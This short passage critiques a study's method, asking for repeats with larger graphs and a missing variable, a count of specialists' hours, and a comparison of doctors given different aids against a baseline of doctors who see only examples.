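The researchers would need to repeat the test with larger graphs and with an important variable missing, because built-in models are likely to do worst under those conditions. They should also count the hours that specialists spent building the graph or extracting the algorithm. Doctors who see only examples might already predict many of the answers correctly, so the useful measure is how much better the other doctors do.
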